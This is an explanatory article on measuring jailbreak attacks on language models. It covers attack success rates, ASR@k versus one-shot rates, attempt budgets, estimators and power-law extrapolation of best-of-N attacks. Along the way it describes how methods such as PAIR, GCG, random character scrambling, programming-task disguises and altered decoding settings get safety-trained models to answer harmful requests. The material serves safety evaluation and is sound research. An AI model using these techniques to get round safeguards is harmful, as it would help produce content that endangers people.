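# Controlling for the number of attempts when comparing attacks on AI models and judging safety claims

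## What an attack success rate counts

Companies that release large language models give them extra training to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Researchers call a model with this training safety-trained. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. To measure how well a jailbreak works, testers try it on each request in a list of harmful ones and report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of those requests on which it worked.

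People use attack success rates to support three kinds of claim. The first is that one class of attack is stronger than another, for instance that attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often than attacks made in a single message. The second is that one model is safer than its rivals. The third is that a defence works, because the rate fell after it was installed. All three depend on what counts as a success when the attacker gets more than one try.

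Each request on the list is called a goal. A judge decides whether the model's reply counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model that applies written criteria. Judges make mistakes, and they have more chances to do so when an attacker submits many replies.

Extra tries help because a model's replies are partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At higher values it picks less likely tokens more often, including ones that begin an answer where the model would usually begin a refusal. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so a new seed can give a new reply to the same prompt. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis,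 Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt that worked in five of ten attempts against the model it was built to attack. Some of the models in the paper varied a little even at temperature zero.

### Goals and attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is normally the fraction of goals counted as achieved, although the name suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed. An attempt is one independent try at a goal, whether a single prompt or a whole conversation, and a goal may receive many attempts. Some rule has to turn the outcomes for each goal into one yes or no, and changing that rule changes what the rate measures.

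Two rules matter most. One-shot ASR gives each goal one attempt and one scored response. ASR@k gives each goal up to k attempts and counts the goal as a success if the judge passes at least one of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the second rule as a formula which, for n goals, comes to

ASR@k = (number of goals with at least one judged success within k attempts) / n.

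A tester can measure ASR@k without an attack by sending the unmodified request k times. This is the resampling baseline, and it can be high. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured it on 100 goals. Vicuna, an old open-weight model, gave a reply that their judge counted as harmful on 58% of goals within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 5% to 9% over the same range.

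The arithmetic for a single goal is short. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and all k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 0.01 this gives 1% at one attempt, about 60% at 90 and about 98% at 400, the values Nguyen and colleagues use as their illustration. The chance passes one half at the 69th attempt. The model's chance of refusing each attempt stays the same throughout.

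The formula applies when attempts are independent and all have the same p. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt changes p along the way, and the turns of one conversation are not independent. Goals also differ in difficulty, so putting the average p of a test set into the formula generally does not give the test set's ASR@k.

Some studies divide successes by attempts. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on 7,826 goals and states that the denominator is attempts. One family of attacks applied six fixed disguises to every goal, which makes 46,956 attempts. Against Opus 4.8, 80 of those attempts succeeded, or 0.17%. The share of goals with at least one success could be anywhere from 0.18% to 1.02%, because 80 successes, with at most six per goal, must cover between 14 and 80 goals.

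In the same results, an attack that searches through a tree of candidate prompts has a success rate of 8.52%, with one attempt per goal. That is fifty times the rate for the disguises. Counting both by goals could shrink the gap to about eightfold. But each tree search attempt is an entire search with many replies from the model, while each disguise attempt is a single prompt. The remaining gap therefore reflects both the quality of the attack and the number of replies it could use.

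### The best prompt and any prompt

A third quantity, which often goes by a similar name, is the success rate of the single best template across all goals. Suppose an attack comes in several versions, each a reusable template into which the tester inserts the goal. The tester can run every template on every goal, calculate a separate rate for each template, and report the highest. ASR@k differs because it lets the successful template vary from goal to goal.

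The same runs can give very different success rates depending on how successes are counted. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran three templates of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, on 100 goals. With three rounds of rewriting against the model Mistral-7B, the templates averaged 59%, the best one reached 69%, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88% of goals. On a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the corresponding figures were 67%, 75% and 93%.

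The gap between 69% and 88% exists because the templates succeed on partly different goals. The best-prompt score averages each template's results over all goals and then takes the highest average, while ASR@k takes the best result for each goal and then averages, so ASR@k can never be lower. The right measure depends on the attacker the tester has in mind. The best-prompt score suits an attacker who publishes one prompt for thousands of strangers to copy, while ASR@k suits one who wants a particular answer and has time to try many templates. Both scores tend to rise with the number of templates, and the best-prompt score rises further when the tester chooses the best template using the same goals on which the rate is reported.

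Papers have used the label "top-1" for both measures. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) used top-1 ASR for the success rate of the single most effective template across all questions, and *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) still uses it that way. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top 1 of K" for at least one success in K tries, and they interpret Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods as using the term the same way. A paper could therefore report either 69% or 88% as the "top-1" result of the Mistral experiment.

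Monteuuis and colleagues combine repeated trials in the opposite way, counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k checks return a harmful verdict. The success rate therefore falls as k grows. For PAIR, it fell from 96% with one check to 80% with ten. If each trial had an independent 50% chance of success, ten trials would give a rate of 99.9% under "at least one" and 0.1% under "all". The strict rule measures how reliable a prompt is, which matters to someone who wants to reuse it, but it is of little use for assessing an attacker who needs only one answer.

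### Units of budget

An ASR@k label gives the number of attempts but not what each attempt contains. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a study of conversational attacks, "ASR@1" means one attempt per goal, but that attempt is a conversation of up to five turns, each made up of one attacker message and the model's reply. The study sensibly adjusted its single-message attacks to use roughly as many calls to the model, though readers cannot tell this from the label "ASR@1".

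The budget is the limit on what an attacker may use to pursue a goal. Testers state it in attempts, turns, model replies, tokens, money or time. The most convenient common unit is the target response, one reply generated by the model under attack. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same unit, the "interaction", which is one exchange with the model plus the steps around it. It also distinguishes retries from restarts. In a retry, the attacker repeats or rewords one turn and keeps the conversation so far. In a restart, the attacker goes back and takes a new path, in the simplest case by starting a new conversation.

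The maximum number of target responses an attack can use is the number of conversations multiplied by the turns per conversation and the responses allowed per turn. Ten conversations of five turns each can use 50 responses, compared with one for a one-shot attack. If the attacker may also retry each turn up to three times, each turn can use four responses and the maximum rises to 200. Zhang and colleagues compared a limit of 50 interactions per goal with a limit of 10. Describing both only as "multi-turn attacks" would hide the fivefold difference in budget.

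An attack's name does not settle its budget either. Four studies from 2026 ran PAIR with these limits:

| Study | How PAIR was set up | Most target responses per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 1 stream of 3 rounds, for each template | 3 |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | up to 5 queries | 5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 parallel streams of 3 rounds | 9 |
| Franco | 8 parallel streams of 12 rounds | 96 |

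These budgets are upper limits, and an attack that stops at its first success will often use less. Still, a reader who used a PAIR score from one study as the baseline in another could be comparing budgets that differ by a factor of 32, even if the models and judges were the same.

An attack can also generate more responses than are candidates for the final verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rewriting attack that draws up to 25 responses per goal and then selects among five final revisions. A report needs both figures, because the first measures the load on the model and the second is the number of chances at the final verdict.

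Attacks that use the same number of target responses can require different amounts of computation. GCG, an attack in the same study that requires access to the model's internals, runs 250 optimisation steps with a batch of 512 candidates before generating the single response that the judge scores. It therefore counts as one target response, the same as asking once. Other attacks call a second model to write prompts or a third to grade them. Conversations also add computation because the model has to read the earlier turns again at each new one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separately counting calls to the target, the prompt writer and the judge, along with gradient computations and the length of responses.

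The unit used to limit an attack should depend on the attacker. Queries are a natural limit for an outsider who reaches a model through a company's paid interface, because each query costs money and risks detection. Luo and Han set their budgets in queries for this reason. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't have to worry about such detection and will care more about computing time.

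### The quantity and its estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a distinction from statistics to decide when two attack success rates (ASRs) can fairly be compared. An ASR is an estimate computed from particular goals, replies and verdicts. Statisticians call the quantity of interest the estimand. Here it could be, for example, the probability that an attack of a given kind, with a given budget, succeeds on a harmful request of the sort that matters. Safety claims are about the estimand, and the ASR is only evidence about it.

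Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients outside it. Now suppose the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three. The comparison would be invalid however many patients took part, because a larger sample would only measure two different quantities more precisely. Comparing ASR@k for one attack with one-shot ASR for another is the same mistake, and they found it in well-cited jailbreak papers.

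To define the quantity, they ask testers to write down a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts: a criterion for which replies would really be harmful, the distribution of goals from which the test list is sampled, and the conditions on the attacker, including information and resources. Testers must also state how the outcomes of several attempts at a goal determine whether the attack succeeded on that goal. Two rates can then be compared if they pass two tests.

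The first test is conceptual coherence, which requires that it make sense to compare the two underlying quantities. A comparison with mismatched k fails this test, even with a perfect judge and a perfect list of goals. The second is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to be a sound measurement of its quantity. A comparison with equal budgets can still fail this test, for example because the list of goals is poor. Chu and colleagues used ten requests to represent forbidden political activities in their comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two would not. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence of danger. The judge may also make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

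Running the same procedure on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained a new model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in the old and new models. Matching the number of attempts is necessary, but so are other corrections.

The framework has different requirements for each of the three claims. For the claim that one class of attack is stronger, the model, the goals, the judge and the budget should all stay fixed while the attack varies. This is hard to do with conversational attacks. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible account of why they might be stronger: early turns set up a harmless-looking context, and by the time the harmful request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted part of the framing. But a conversation also draws more replies from the model than a single message does, and attackers often restart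 it, so a higher ASR alone could reflect the context, the extra tries or both.

To support a claim that one model is safer than another, researchers should test both with the same attack and budget, and the judge has to be about equally accurate on both models' replies. Readers cannot rank two developers' models by comparing a one-shot rate from one with an ASR@10 from the other.

A test of whether a defence works should give the attacker the same number of attempts with and without it, as Luo and Han do. That number should also be close to what an attacker could make in practice. A filter that cuts one-shot ASR from 10% to 1% is a real improvement, but if users can resend a request as often as they like, most of the risk comes from repeated attempts, which one-shot ASR doesn't measure.

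## How success grows with the number of attempts

The formula 1 - (1 - p)^k describes a single goal. A test set holds many goals, and even with the same model and the same attack, one goal may yield a harmful answer on every third attempt and another on one attempt in ten thousand. Write p_i for the chance that one attempt at goal i succeeds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, apply the formula to each goal and average the results to get the rate for the whole set. For n goals,

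ASR@k = (1/n) × the sum over all goals of [1 - (1 - p_i)^k].

This is an expected value, so the results of a real test will vary around it. Applying the formula to the average p_i instead overestimates it, sometimes by enough to reverse a ranking.

### Rankings that cross

In a hypothetical comparison, system X gives a harmful answer on 5% of attempts at every goal, while system Y gives one on 60% of attempts at a tenth of the goals and never gives one for the other goals.

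| Attempts per goal | ASR of system X | ASR of system Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

With one attempt per goal, Y looks slightly worse than X, but from the second attempt on, X looks worse. By the fiftieth, X has given a harmful answer on nearly every goal, while Y stays at 10% because no number of attempts will succeed on its other goals. Y is the better choice against persistent attackers, and its developers know which tenth of the goals to work on.

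One-shot ASR is the average of the p_i, and very different sets of p_i can have the same average. If one-shot ASR is 5%, ASR@50 can be anywhere from 5% to 92%. It is 5% when 5% of goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never do. It is 92% when every goal has the same p, as in System X. Differences between goals always lower ASR@k from that maximum, because the curve 1 - (1 - p)^k flattens as p rises, so a goal with above-average p raises ASR@k by less than a goal equally far below average lowers it. For System Y, putting the average of 6% into the single-goal formula gives about 95% at 50 attempts, but the true figure is 10%.

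Crossings also happen in practice. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One used ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that the attacker appends to a request, and the other changed letters and capitals at random. ADV-LLM had the higher one-shot ASR, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Researchers who tested only one attempt would have misjudged which attack was stronger for an attacker who could make 15 or more.

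One-shot ASR and ASR@k at large k depend on different goals. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 0.004% for a goal with p = 1%, 37% for one with p = 0.1%, and 90% for one with p = 0.01%. ASR@1,000 therefore depends mainly on how many goals have a p of around 0.1% or lower, and those goals add almost nothing to one-shot ASR. Suppose new safety training lowers p from 0.1% to 0.001% on half the goals in a test set. One-shot ASR falls by about 0.05 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect, while ASR@1,000 falls by 31 points.

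### Computing ASR@k from stored responses

Testers don't have to run a separate experiment for each k. They can draw M responses per goal, judge them all, and calculate ASR@k for every k up to M. Suppose s of the M responses to a goal are successes. An attacker with only k attempts would have seen k of those responses, and any selection of k is equally likely. The chance that the selection contains at least one success is

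1 - C(M - s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the goal has fewer than k failures, every selection includes a success and the value is 1. The average over goals is the estimate of ASR@k. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use this estimator, which researchers had earlier developed for testing models that write code.

A simpler method is to substitute s/M for p in 1 - (1 - p)^k. With 5 successes in 100 responses and k = 10, this shortcut gives 40.1%, while the exact estimator gives 41.6%. That difference is harmless, but the shortcut becomes badly misleading when k is larger than M. If the true p for a goal is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 responses will include no successes. The shortcut then gives a risk of zero for any number of attempts, even though the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over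 99%.

The exact estimator avoids this bias, but Feng and colleagues point out that it cannot be used when k is above M. When k = M, only one selection is possible, so the estimate is just the share of goals with at least one success, and a few lucky responses can change it a lot. In a heavily defended setting where about one response in 450 succeeded, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8% with a new seed, although the success rate per response hardly changed.

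The same stored responses also show how soon an attacker can expect to succeed. Put the M responses in random order. The s successes divide the M - s failures into s + 1 gaps, counting the stretches before the first success and after the last, and on average the gaps are equally long. The first success therefore comes, on average, at position

1 + (M - s)/(s + 1) = (M + 1)/(s + 1).

If 1 of 100 responses succeeds, the expected number of queries to the first success is 50.5. If 49 succeed, it is about 2. This number can be calculated only for goals with at least one success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report its median over those goals, so a reader also needs ASR@k to know how many goals the median leaves out.

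Reporting both ASR@100 and the median number of queries to the first success shows differences that either figure alone would miss. On an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an attack that disguised requests as programming tasks reached 95% of goals within 100 attempts, and random character changes reached 89%. Across the three model families in the study, the median was between 1.5 and 1.8 queries for the disguise and between 11 and 25 for the character changes, at least six times as many. ASR@100 could not show this difference on the Llama model because both attacks were close to the maximum.

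### Attempts that repeat one another

All of this assumes that the k attempts are separate draws. If a tester draws one response to a goal with p = 5% and copies it 99 times, the chance of at least one success among the hundred is still 5%, whereas a hundred separate draws would give about 99%. Counting accidental copies as attempts therefore makes a system look safer than it is.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this fault in their own software. Their programming disguise was a fixed template, so it produced one prompt per goal, while the character attack produced a hundred. They had also set the model's temperature to zero and fixed the seed, which removed random draws. The disguise's hundred "attempts" therefore differed only through tiny numerical variations in how the server processed batches of requests. Nobody could have noticed the fault by reading the responses, because each was a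 genuine reply from the model.

The team then audited 95 test conditions from the whole project. They found the fault in 6 of the 18 conditions in one round of experiments and in the matching conditions of three earlier rounds. The success rates per response were still valid as one-shot rates, but ASR@100 did not describe an attacker's search over repeated attempts. The team raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and repeated the full set of experiments. Raising it only for the template would have added another difference between the attacks.

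Their check for this problem, which takes one line of code, counts the distinct responses to each goal, takes the median over goals, and divides by the number of attempts. After the repair, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. A low value can be harmless, because a filter that blocks requests returns the same stock refusal each time, and a model that refuses consistently may write nearly identical refusals. They therefore recommend treating a low value as a warning rather than an automatic error, which would reject the results of the strongest defences. A value near 1 doesn't prove that the attempts are independent either, since two replies that differ by a comma count as distinct. Still, the check is so easy to run that there is little reason to leave it out.

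### The power law

A tester who has drawn 100 responses per goal cannot directly observe the success rate after 10,000. Researchers have tried to estimate it by finding a formula for how ASR@k grows with k and extrapolating. They usually write N for the number of attempts and call the attack "best-of-N".

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) published the first such formula in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They randomly scrambled letters, changed capitalisation and added character noise in 159 harmful requests, then sent each model up to 10,000 versions of each request. They checked by hand the replies their automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000.

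Randomly changing the prompt worked better than resending it unchanged. With 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, random changes achieved 24% of the attack's goals, 3.5 times the rate from resending the original request. At temperature zero, resending text requests 500 times achieved very little, as expected if the attempts were nearly identical.

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves became roughly straight when they plotted the logarithm of -log(ASR) against the logarithm of k. A straight line on such a plot is a power law,

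-log(ASR@k) = a × k^(-b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When ASR is high, -log(ASR) is close to 1 - ASR, the share of goals still unbroken. The law then means that multiplying the number of attempts by ten always shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor. With b = 0.3, that factor is about one half.

Under a power law, ASR keeps rising with more attempts, but slowly. A line through the two Claude figures has b = 0.28 and puts ASR at 90% after about 220,000 attempts. The paper tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. Its text forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, which is good for a tenfold extrapolation, but they were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. For some models, including GPT-4o, the observed curve also bent slightly below the straight line, meaning the unbroken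 share fell faster than the power law predicts.

A power law is puzzling because the chance that one goal remains unbroken after k attempts is (1 - p_i)^k, which falls exponentially, faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed that each individual goal did follow an exponential. They found that the power law comes from how difficulty is distributed across the goals.

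After k attempts, most of the goals still unbroken have p_i below roughly 1/k, so the unbroken share is about the same as the share of goals with p_i below 1/k. If the share of goals with p_i below some small x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is a power law with exponent b. For example, when the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so b is close to 1 at large k. The converse has also been proved. Under mild conditions, a lasting power law requires the share of goals with p_i below x to be proportional to x^b for small x.

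This explains why the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law in the 2024 data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every goal against that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard goals to slow the curve. The exponent b therefore describes the combination of a model, an attack and a list of goals, and testers have no reason to expect it to hold for another list.

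### Fitting the difficulty of goals

If the distribution of difficulty determines the curve, it makes sense to estimate that distribution directly. Feng and colleagues assume that the p_i follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α controls how many goals lie near zero, and a small α means many very hard goals. Averaging the chance of k failures over this distribution gives, for large k,

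ASR@k ≈ 1 - c × k^(-α),

where c depends on α and β. This is again a power law in the unbroken share, with α as the exponent.

The authors estimate α from the number of successes on each goal, using a likelihood that allows for the randomness of a small sample. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as probably hard, where the s/M shortcut would treat it as impossible. In their preferred version they start from the measured ASR after m attempts and extend it:

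predicted ASR@k = 1 - (1 - ASR@m) × (m/k)^α.

If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3, the formula gives 80% at 1,000 attempts. With α = 0.6, it gives 90%. Two systems with the same measured rate can therefore have different success rates when attackers make more attempts. The counts for individual goals can distinguish such systems, but published tables of ASR usually omit them.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the s/M shortcut. The largest error was for random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where they predicted 82.5% and measured 88.6%. The errors were small, but in nine of the twelve combinations the prediction was too low, which makes a model look safer than it is. The prediction was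 too high in two combinations, and in the last one the rate was already 100%.

The number of goals matters as well as the number of attempts. The average error was 1.7 points with 159 goals, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. The paper also warns that a change in the mix of requests may change α and β, and therefore every extrapolation based on them.

### Curves that bend

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a sufficiently strong attack can change the form of the law. They compared plain repeated sampling with sampling after two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, had added text to the prompt. Without an attack, the unbroken share fell as a power of k. With a strong one it fell as

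C × k^(-ν) × e^(-μk),

a power law multiplied by an exponential, where C, ν and μ are constants. At small k the power dominates, and at large k the exponential takes over.

The derivation depends on the safest prompts in the population. If some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of failure, μ is positive, and the unbroken share falls sharply beyond a certain number of attempts. Both regimes also appear in the paper's simplified model of text generation, which is borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In that model, an attack shifts probability towards clusters of unsafe answers. Some prompts stay almost perfectly safe if the shift is weak, but none do if it is strong.

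Halving the unbroken share takes ten times as many attempts under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, but at most 69 more attempts under an exponential with μ = 0.01. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the results of attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, clearly departed from the power law. Results for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and this reading of the crossover. The study covers five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Biroli tested the two main models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 400 harmful prompts each, and the other three on 100. For the two main models, Biroli fitted the growth law to at most 100 prompt variants per goal and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000.

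The design also separates two kinds of attempt that most studies combine. An attacker can send a new variant of the prompt or ask for another completion of the same one. In this study a variant was usually the same prompt with random noise added to its internal numerical representation, although Biroli also tested the character changes of Hughes and colleagues. On each main model, every goal received 100 variants with 300 completions each, or 12 million completions in total. If the attacker sends v variants of goal i and draws c completions of each, the chance of success is

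1 - [the average over variants of (1 - p)^c]^v,

where p now depends on both the goal and the variant.

The chance of success depends on how attempts are split between new variants of a request and repeated completions of the same variant. Suppose half of all variants succeed on 20% of completions and the other half never succeed. Ten variants with one completion each give a 65% chance of success. One variant with ten completions gives 45%, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that cannot work. A paper could report either figure as ASR@10. Biroli proves that, for a fixed number of completions, new variants are on average at least as effective as repeats. Repeats can still be worthwhile when the attacker is limited by computing power, because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

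Biroli's growth law comes from a physical analogy in which each goal has a barrier that a response must cross to become harmful. The barrier's height depends partly on the goal and partly on the prompt variant, and the chance of crossing falls exponentially with height. Across goals, the heights roughly follow a bell curve, so the logarithms of the p_i do too, which makes the p_i log-normal. This distribution has too few extremely hard goals to produce a power law. The unbroken share therefore falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic plot, which means that the exponent rises with the number of attempts.

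The measurements on the 7B Qwen model support this. With the stricter of the two automated judges, the local exponent, which is the slope of the curve at a given point, was 0.24 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. A forecast that assumed a constant slope of 0.24 would be that about 44% of the goals unbroken at 100 attempts remain unbroken at 3,000. The slopes Biroli measured imply about 22%.

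In the extrapolation from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the log-normal law's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, depending on the model and the judge. The predictions of Feng and colleagues' Beta law were off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.9, and those of a simple power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20. However, the simple power law did slightly better than the Beta law on the 7B model under the stricter judge.

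Biroli also fitted the law to half the goals and used it to predict results for the other half. This generally worked well, but the forecast for the 3B model under the more lenient judge was off by a factor of nearly three. In a list of 200 goals, one or two very hard ones can determine the end of the curve, and a law fitted to other goals can't predict how hard those will be.

### Is the crossover a property of the model?

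Biroli explains the crossover by the same sensitivity to individual goals. On a finite list, the share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is a sum of exponentials, one for each goal. As k grows, the terms for easier goals vanish until only the hardest goal contributes, and the curve becomes a pure exponential regardless of the model. Biroli places this change at about 1/p attempts, where p is the hardest goal's success probability per attempt.

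To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 goals and plotted the median curve over 300 subsets for each size. Every subset followed the general law until its own hardest goal dominated the curve, and this happened later for larger subsets. If the exponential were a property of the model, adding goals should not have delayed it.

That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Halder and colleagues saw the crossover under GCG and AutoDAN, and Biroli states that the barrier model does not describe iterative attacks like these. Finite lists could still account for their result, since a strong attack raises p on every goal, so the hardest goal takes over within the number of attempts the experiment can make. A direct test would repeat their strongest attack with lists of several sizes. If the bend stayed in place as the list grew,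 the model would have a minimum failure rate that applies to every goal.

The takeover point also depends on the judge. Under the more lenient judge, the takeover on the 3B model came at around 100 attempts. But Biroli checked 97 of the replies that only this judge had flagged on the 20 hardest goals, and only 2 were harmful, so the end of that curve mostly reflects false positives. Under the stricter judge, the fitted law predicts the takeover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment.

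### Extending a safety result to more attempts

A developer who has tested a model with 100 attempts per goal may want to make a claim about 10,000. A fixed power law is the most reassuring of the three forms, because the share of unbroken goals shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. With a drifting exponent, each tenfold increase removes a larger fraction of the unbroken goals than the last. If the exponential crossover is a property of the model, the model could look robust up to some number of attempts and fail on nearly all the remaining goals soon after.

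Most of the known forecasting errors are underestimates. Hughes and colleagues underestimated ASR where it ended up high, Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low in nine of twelve cases, and Biroli's measured exponents rose above the fitted ones. A forecast from a fixed power law is therefore better treated as a low estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve than as a central one. False positives, however, push estimates upward, because they also accumulate with attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

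The evidence is also narrow. Biroli extrapolates a hundredfold, but only for two small models from one family, and Feng and colleagues extrapolate tenfold. Neither shows that a law fitted to 100 attempts holds at a million on a frontier model.

The power laws, the crossover and the log-normal all have ASR eventually reaching 100%, so they don't allow for goals that can never succeed, which are the majority in system Y. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead proposes a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. This curve relates success to the attacker's computing power, so its constants are not comparable with exponents measured per attempt.

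It is hard to establish by sampling whether a real system has such a ceiling. If 100 independent attempts at a goal all fail, p could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, success within 1,000 attempts is practically certain. After 10,000 failures the upper limit is 0.03%, so the chance of success over the next 10,000 attempts could still be as high as 95%. A claim that a goal is unbreakable therefore needs to include a number of attempts.

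Instead of extending a curve, researchers can estimate the tiny probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for harmful outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too many responses. One approach splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of three steps has a one in 100 chance, the event has a one in a million chance.

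In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead interrupt responses partway through. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare failure, and weight the results to compensate. They use signals from inside the model to choose these responses, so they don't need to train a second model to propose responses.

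Once a tester has estimated p for a particular hard goal, the single-goal formula gives the risk for any number of independent attempts, without assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across goals. If p is one in a million, the risk is about 1% after 10,000 attempts and 63% after a million. But the estimate applies only to the prompts the tester used, and an attacker who finds a better variant will have a higher p. Outside testers who can only send messages to a model also can't use methods that read its internal signals.

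## Published comparisons re-run with equal attempts

The curves for two attacks can cross, so a published ranking based on unequal numbers of attempts may not hold when the numbers are equal. Researchers have redone several comparisons of single-prompt attacks with equal numbers of attempts. Some reported advantages disappeared or reversed, while others held, especially on newer models.

### 392 responses against one

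In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an attack called Generation Exploitation. It changes the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token, and leaves the harmful request unchanged. The settings include temperature, top-k (which restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens) and top-p (which restricts it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p). On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the end of the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

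Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how many responses each figure was based on. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each goal and then generated a single response with the final suffix. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and a separate judge decided whether it counted as a success. The 31% for GCG is therefore a one-shot ASR, while the 89% for Generation Exploitation is close to an ASR@392.

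The two figures can't show whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces a new suffix at each of its 500 steps, so a tester could send 392 of them and count the goal as achieved if any response succeeded. In their own experiment, they examined the other attack and tested whether its decoding settings had added anything beyond the extra responses.

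### What the decoding settings added

The re-run used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, with 49 responses for every combination, or 2,401 per request for each model. That was enough to calculate one-shot ASR and ASR@49 separately for each setting. The re-run also included temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, whereas Huang and colleagues had stopped at 1.0.

On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, one-shot ASR stayed at around 20% at all settings except the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose with temperature and with higher top-k and top-p values, which allow less likely tokens. The replication partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make a model more vulnerable, if "more vulnerable" means more likely to give a harmful answer when asked once.

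The explanation is that higher temperatures lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many goals but raised it from practically zero to a small positive chance for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in one-shot ASR, but not over 49 attempts.

A made-up example shows how big the effect can be. Suppose a model with little randomness always answers 20% of goals and never answers the rest. One-shot ASR and ASR@49 are then both 20%. Suppose more randomness lowers the chance of an answer to 80% on the goals it always answered and raises it to 5% on the others. One-shot ASR is still 20%, but ASR@49 is about 94%.

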